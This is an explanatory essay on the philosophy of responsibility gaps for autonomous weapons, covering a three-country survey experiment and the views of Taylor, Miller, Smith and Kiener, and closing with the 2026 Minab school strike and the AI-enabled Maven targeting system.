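How much damage a gap does depends partly on how people react to harm, which researchers can measure. Danaher warned that a retribution gap could also weaken trust in the rule of law. Kneer and Christen ran a survey experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany to test whether people do look for someone to blame. They recruited 398 people through online platforms and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

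The participants read a story based on Sparrow's example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They all then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible.

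Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot by | General more responsible with AI pilot by |
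|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Contrary to Sparrow's expectation, people did not balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. The average rating for EMEX2 was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and in Japan it was not significantly different from the midpoint. American and German participants clearly held the general responsible only when the pilot was an AI, while Japanese participants did so in both versions. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions in any country.

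This gives Wood some support, since people do hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible. But they still held the general less responsible for the AI's crime than the human pilot for the same crime, and they assigned a good deal of responsibility to a machine that nearly all philosophers think cannot bear it. Kneer and Christen worry that those with something to hide could exploit this. An arms firm or a ministry that had cut corners, for example, would benefit if the public blamed EMEX2.

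Kneer and Christen read the results as support for Danaher, which goes a little further than their questions did. They asked about responsibility but not about whether anyone should be punished. They also used a single story, and all three countries are rich democracies. The most important limit for Taylor's argument is that participants could rate only the pilot and the general, not the air force, the state or the manufacturer. The combined rating is just an average of the two individual scores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether blaming an organisation would satisfy people, or whether they would still blame the general and the machine. Adding the air force and the manufacturer to the list of candidates would be an easy way to test this.

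### Explainable AI and an unfinished book

Taylor has since considered other ways to fill the gap. *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (2025) discusses techniques that give people some understanding of how an AI system works. Taylor finds significant limits to how far existing techniques can close a gap that arises because people do not know what a system will do. He thinks that keeping someone responsible may require different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones.

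With weapons, whether anyone can be blamed depends largely on when the explanation comes. If engineers learn during testing that a drone identifies soldiers mainly by the shape of their packs, they can foresee that it will attack hikers, and an army that deploys it anyway has no excuse. If they learn this only after an attack, the victims' families get their explanation, but nobody knew in time to be blamed for ignoring the problem.

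Taylor published another paper in 2025, *Representative Robots*, with a subtitle about whether AI systems can act in our name. This question matters for responsibility because a state may have to answer for what its representatives do, even when its leaders did not choose the particular act.

Taylor says on his university page that one of his two current projects is about how AI might undermine responsibility and democratic governance, and how to prevent this. He is also writing a book called *The Responsibility Gap: Maintaining Control in an AI Society*. An earlier CV on Stockholm University's website and the CV covering his 2025 work both list it as a manuscript in progress.

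## Other philosophers on collective responsibility for autonomous weapons

Oimann's 2023 survey cites Taylor's 2021 article three times but does not assess its main claim, that groups can be to blame. Oimann rejects Taylor's point about the number of people involved and counts him among those who think groups are not agents. Oimann makes more use of Taylor's distinction between responsibility gaps and remedial gaps, to argue that compensation does nothing about the victims' resentment.

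Oimann's main example of collective responsibility as a solution is Sven Nyholm's account rather than Taylor's. Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion and under the parent's supervision. He argues that the robot collaborates with the people who start and supervise its work, so those people are responsible for what it does. Oimann objects that this could unfairly blame commanders merely because of their rank. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is also hard to apply, because it makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, and some writers doubt that a weapon, which cannot act consciously, can commit a crime.

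In an undated draft, *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman cites Taylor only in a list of writers who make Sparrow's argument or similar ones. This is only partly right, since Taylor wrote the article to answer Sparrow's objection.

Schieman thinks soldiers and their commanders have always shared responsibility for killing in war, and that this is enough to deal with autonomous weapons. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty, and so were the superiors who kept him on duty. Commanders are likewise at fault if they give a weapon a task they know it is unfit for. His model of good practice is the US Navy's use of Aegis, a system that defends ships against missiles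 and aircraft. The navy generally lets it fire without human approval only as a last resort at close range, where people react too slowly and the system is less likely to mistake an airliner for a missile.

But Green's superiors had plenty of warning, unlike a commander whose weapon has passed every test. Schieman's example therefore helps most in cases where we could already find someone to blame.

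Smith (*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2022), Miller (2025) and Kiener (*AI and Responsibility*, 2024) defend views that overlap more with Taylor's. None cites Taylor's 2021 article, although Kiener published in the same journal.

### Is a group more than its members?

On List and Pettit's theory of group agents, a ministry can be to blame even if none of its members is. Miller rejects this and holds that collective responsibility belongs to individuals, who bear it jointly. In Miller's example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video and concludes that he is, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person does one part of the job toward an end they all share, and none of them would pursue that end unless the others did too. On Miller's view, each is responsible for their own part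 and, jointly with the others, for the man's death, but the crew as an entity bears no responsibility of its own.

Miller applies this to weapons that learn. Politicians and commanders who know, or should know, that such a weapon is unpredictable are morally responsible if they deploy it and it kills unjustly. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller wrote that "there is not a moral responsibility gap" in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, an April 2025 policy note for an international commission set up by the Dutch government. In the journal article that followed in October, Miller says only that there is arguably no gap.

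Miller's argument applies to people who ignore a serious risk, but not to those who take a reasonable one. Miller also says that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy. The people who deployed the weapon could therefore be jointly responsible for a wrongful killing without any of them deserving blame. That would leave Sparrow's gap open, because the gap is about blame.

Miller and Taylor also disagree about punishing organisations. Miller would allow courts to hold a military unit criminally liable, but only because its members are jointly at fault. The guilty unit would consist only of those members, who could include people who merely failed to stop or report the others. Commanders would normally face heavier penalties than their subordinates. This approach protects innocent employees better than a fine on the whole ministry would. But it can't assign responsibility when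 a badly designed procedure leads careful people to a terrible decision, which is when treating the group as a separate agent would be most useful.

In *Uncovering the gap*, Joan Llorca Albareda treats this disagreement as a choice everyone in the debate has to make. Those who keep looking for responsible individuals, as Miller does, face the problem of many hands, while those who accept responsible collectives, as Taylor does, face a problem about collective agency. Which problem we face depends on what kind of agency we think AI has. A lone engineer with an unpredictable weapon is a difficult case for this view, because no other person or group is involved.

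### Can the weapon share the responsibility?

Taylor's groups consist of people and the organisations they form. Niël Conradie argued in 2023 that we should attribute responsibility to collectives that include the machines as well. When the weapon is outside the group, its choice of target comes between the group's decision and the deaths, which is why Sparrow doubts that anyone else is responsible for a wrongful attack. Including the weapon in the group makes that choice something the group itself did. According to Oimann, Jai Galliott goes further and allows that machines themselves may bear a share of the responsibility.

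However, including the weapon in the group does not give the group more control. A squadron that cannot predict its drone's behaviour still cannot predict it if we count the drone as a member rather than as equipment. In practice, the blame would also have to fall on the human members, who could still complain that they had done nothing wrong.

List thinks AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents themselves. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, some arrangement transfers liability for what they do, or both. A weapon that merely hits the right targets would not meet the first condition. Transferring liability is much easier, but on its own it closes only the remedial gap.

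List's comparison is awkward for Taylor, because someone who says that a ministry can be guilty without having feelings of its own cannot excuse a machine just because it has none. Miller points to a difference that would help Taylor. A company consists partly of people, whose actions make up the company's actions, but a robot has no people in it.

Daniel Tigard replies that we can still sanction a machine, for example by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. These measures might prevent another wrongful attack, but they are hard to tell apart from repairs. A ministry that changes its procedures after a scandal is also repairing itself in a sense, but its staff, unlike a machine, can recognise the change as a response to something they did wrong.

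### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible, not too few. He understands responsibility as answerability. People who are answerable for a harm can reasonably be expected to give their reasons for acting as they did, and they often owe the victims this explanation. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled that obligation.

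Kiener's example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he was careful. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that when we fail to do what a reason requires, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Since the driver cannot bring the child back, the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

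In one of Kiener's cases, an engineer's software makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused an accident alone, but together they cause a crash in patchy fog. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash. By the same reasoning, many people would be answerable for a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon, including those who trained and tested it and the officer who launched it.

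It is impractical to demand answers from everyone, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Kiener suggests that a person can volunteer to answer, which gives others permission to hold them responsible. Taylor's group agents could offer another solution. A ministry, for example, could collect what each contributor knows and give the family one account of the attack, which would tell them far more than an engineer who had seen only one part of the project could.

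Taylor, however, asks who is a fitting target of blame, and Kiener's lorry driver is not one. Kiener replies that those who believe in a responsibility gap have to explain why we would still need blame if we had a fair system for making people answer. If an inquiry finds someone at fault, we can blame that person. Sparrow would say that the threat of prosecution makes soldiers careful, but an inquiry that exposes negligence preserves that threat. In the remaining cases, everyone was careful and the relatives still want someone to suffer for the death, but it isn't obvious that they are entitled to this.

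### Assigning responsibility by design

Kiener and Miller mostly look for people who are already responsible when the harm occurs. Smith thinks institutions can make people responsible by assigning responsibility to them fairly. He takes the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society's institutions determine what share of its wealth each person can claim.

Smith argues for starting with institutions mainly because it would be unfair to leave everything to individuals. Suppose a drone enters a building ahead of the soldiers and must classify the person inside as an enemy fighter or not within a split second. It relies on radar and laser readings that its commander cannot easily interpret, and the commander has no time to step in. Institutions also shape what the commander can do, through training and the design of the equipment. And civilians need assurance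 that soldiers will not abuse their power, which no soldier can give them just by behaving well.

Smith then separates the ways we hold people accountable. A manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander loses a promotion and someone else faces prosecution. To distribute accountability fairly, Smith uses Rawls's veil of ignorance and asks what rules people would choose if they did not know which position in the system they would occupy. Since they might be a young lieutenant, they would reject rules that put all the blame on the lieutenant for a weapon that powerful people had designed and bought. But they would not excuse the lieutenant completely, because they might instead be someone who has to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

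Smith, who teaches military ethics, has seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and, indirectly, to influence what the armed forces buy. The simulations contain no civilians. The consultants contribute too indirectly to be blamed in the ordinary way, but Smith thinks it is deeply unfair that they escape accountability while a new lieutenant is held fully accountable. Taylor also draws attention to people like them when he appeals to the military-industrial complex. Smith's account of what they should face is clearer, because he does not need to show that the complex is an agent or that it deserves blame as a whole.

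The drawback is that fair rules cannot make a careful person guilty. Someone behind the veil might accept the risk of losing a promotion over an unavoidable accident, but would hardly accept the risk of prison. Criminal punishment would probably still depend on fault, so if nobody was at fault, nobody would deserve it. Smith avoids this problem only by redefining responsibility, and Sparrow need not accept the new definition.

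Miller also relies on institutional design, but uses it to create duties before anything goes wrong. An air force could create a post whose holder has to verify every target. An officer who accepts the post and then approves targets without checking them has neglected a duty and deserves blame. Creating such duties can mean that someone is at fault in some cases where otherwise nobody would have been.

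The officer must be able to do the job, though. Miller imagines a suicide bomber about to destroy much of a city, with civilians nearby and only a machine able to react in time. An operator could press an override button but would have no time to judge whether to press it. Miller holds the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon jointly responsible for what it does here. He accepts at most that such a use poses a hard dilemma, and he would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. Miller therefore denies that there is a responsibility gap but permits fewer weapons than Taylor's argument might.

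### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped the campaign strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

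Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). These statements don't settle whether Maven played any part in the choice of the school.

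The Minab case tests how well each view helps to trace responsibility across several organisations. It cannot show whether autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, because Maven supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon.

If the officials' account is correct, some people were probably at fault. Miller would start with the analysts and commanders. He says analysts must check the targets an AI system suggests and resist relying on it too much, so those who approved the school without checking could share the blame with whoever ignored the warnings. Smith would ask whether they had a fair chance to check. A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, does not show that anyone was rushed, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets weeks ahead. But if analysts had too little time, whoever set the pace should bear more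 responsibility than the analysts.

Taylor's idea of group agents would matter most if every analyst had followed the rules and the rules were bad. Suppose no procedure required anyone to compare old intelligence with recent images before a strike. The armed forces could then be to blame for running such a system, much as the official inquiry blamed the ferry company for its sloppy routines. The investigation would have to look at how the organisation updated its target lists as well as who approved this target.

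On Kiener's view, everyone who contributed to the strike and had a duty to guard against such deaths owes the families an answer now, even if no one has proved negligence. But a supplier can't tell whether it owes an answer unless it knows whether its product contributed, and Amodei said that he did not know. The armed forces may be the only ones with records that show whether Anthropic's or Palantir's products contributed.
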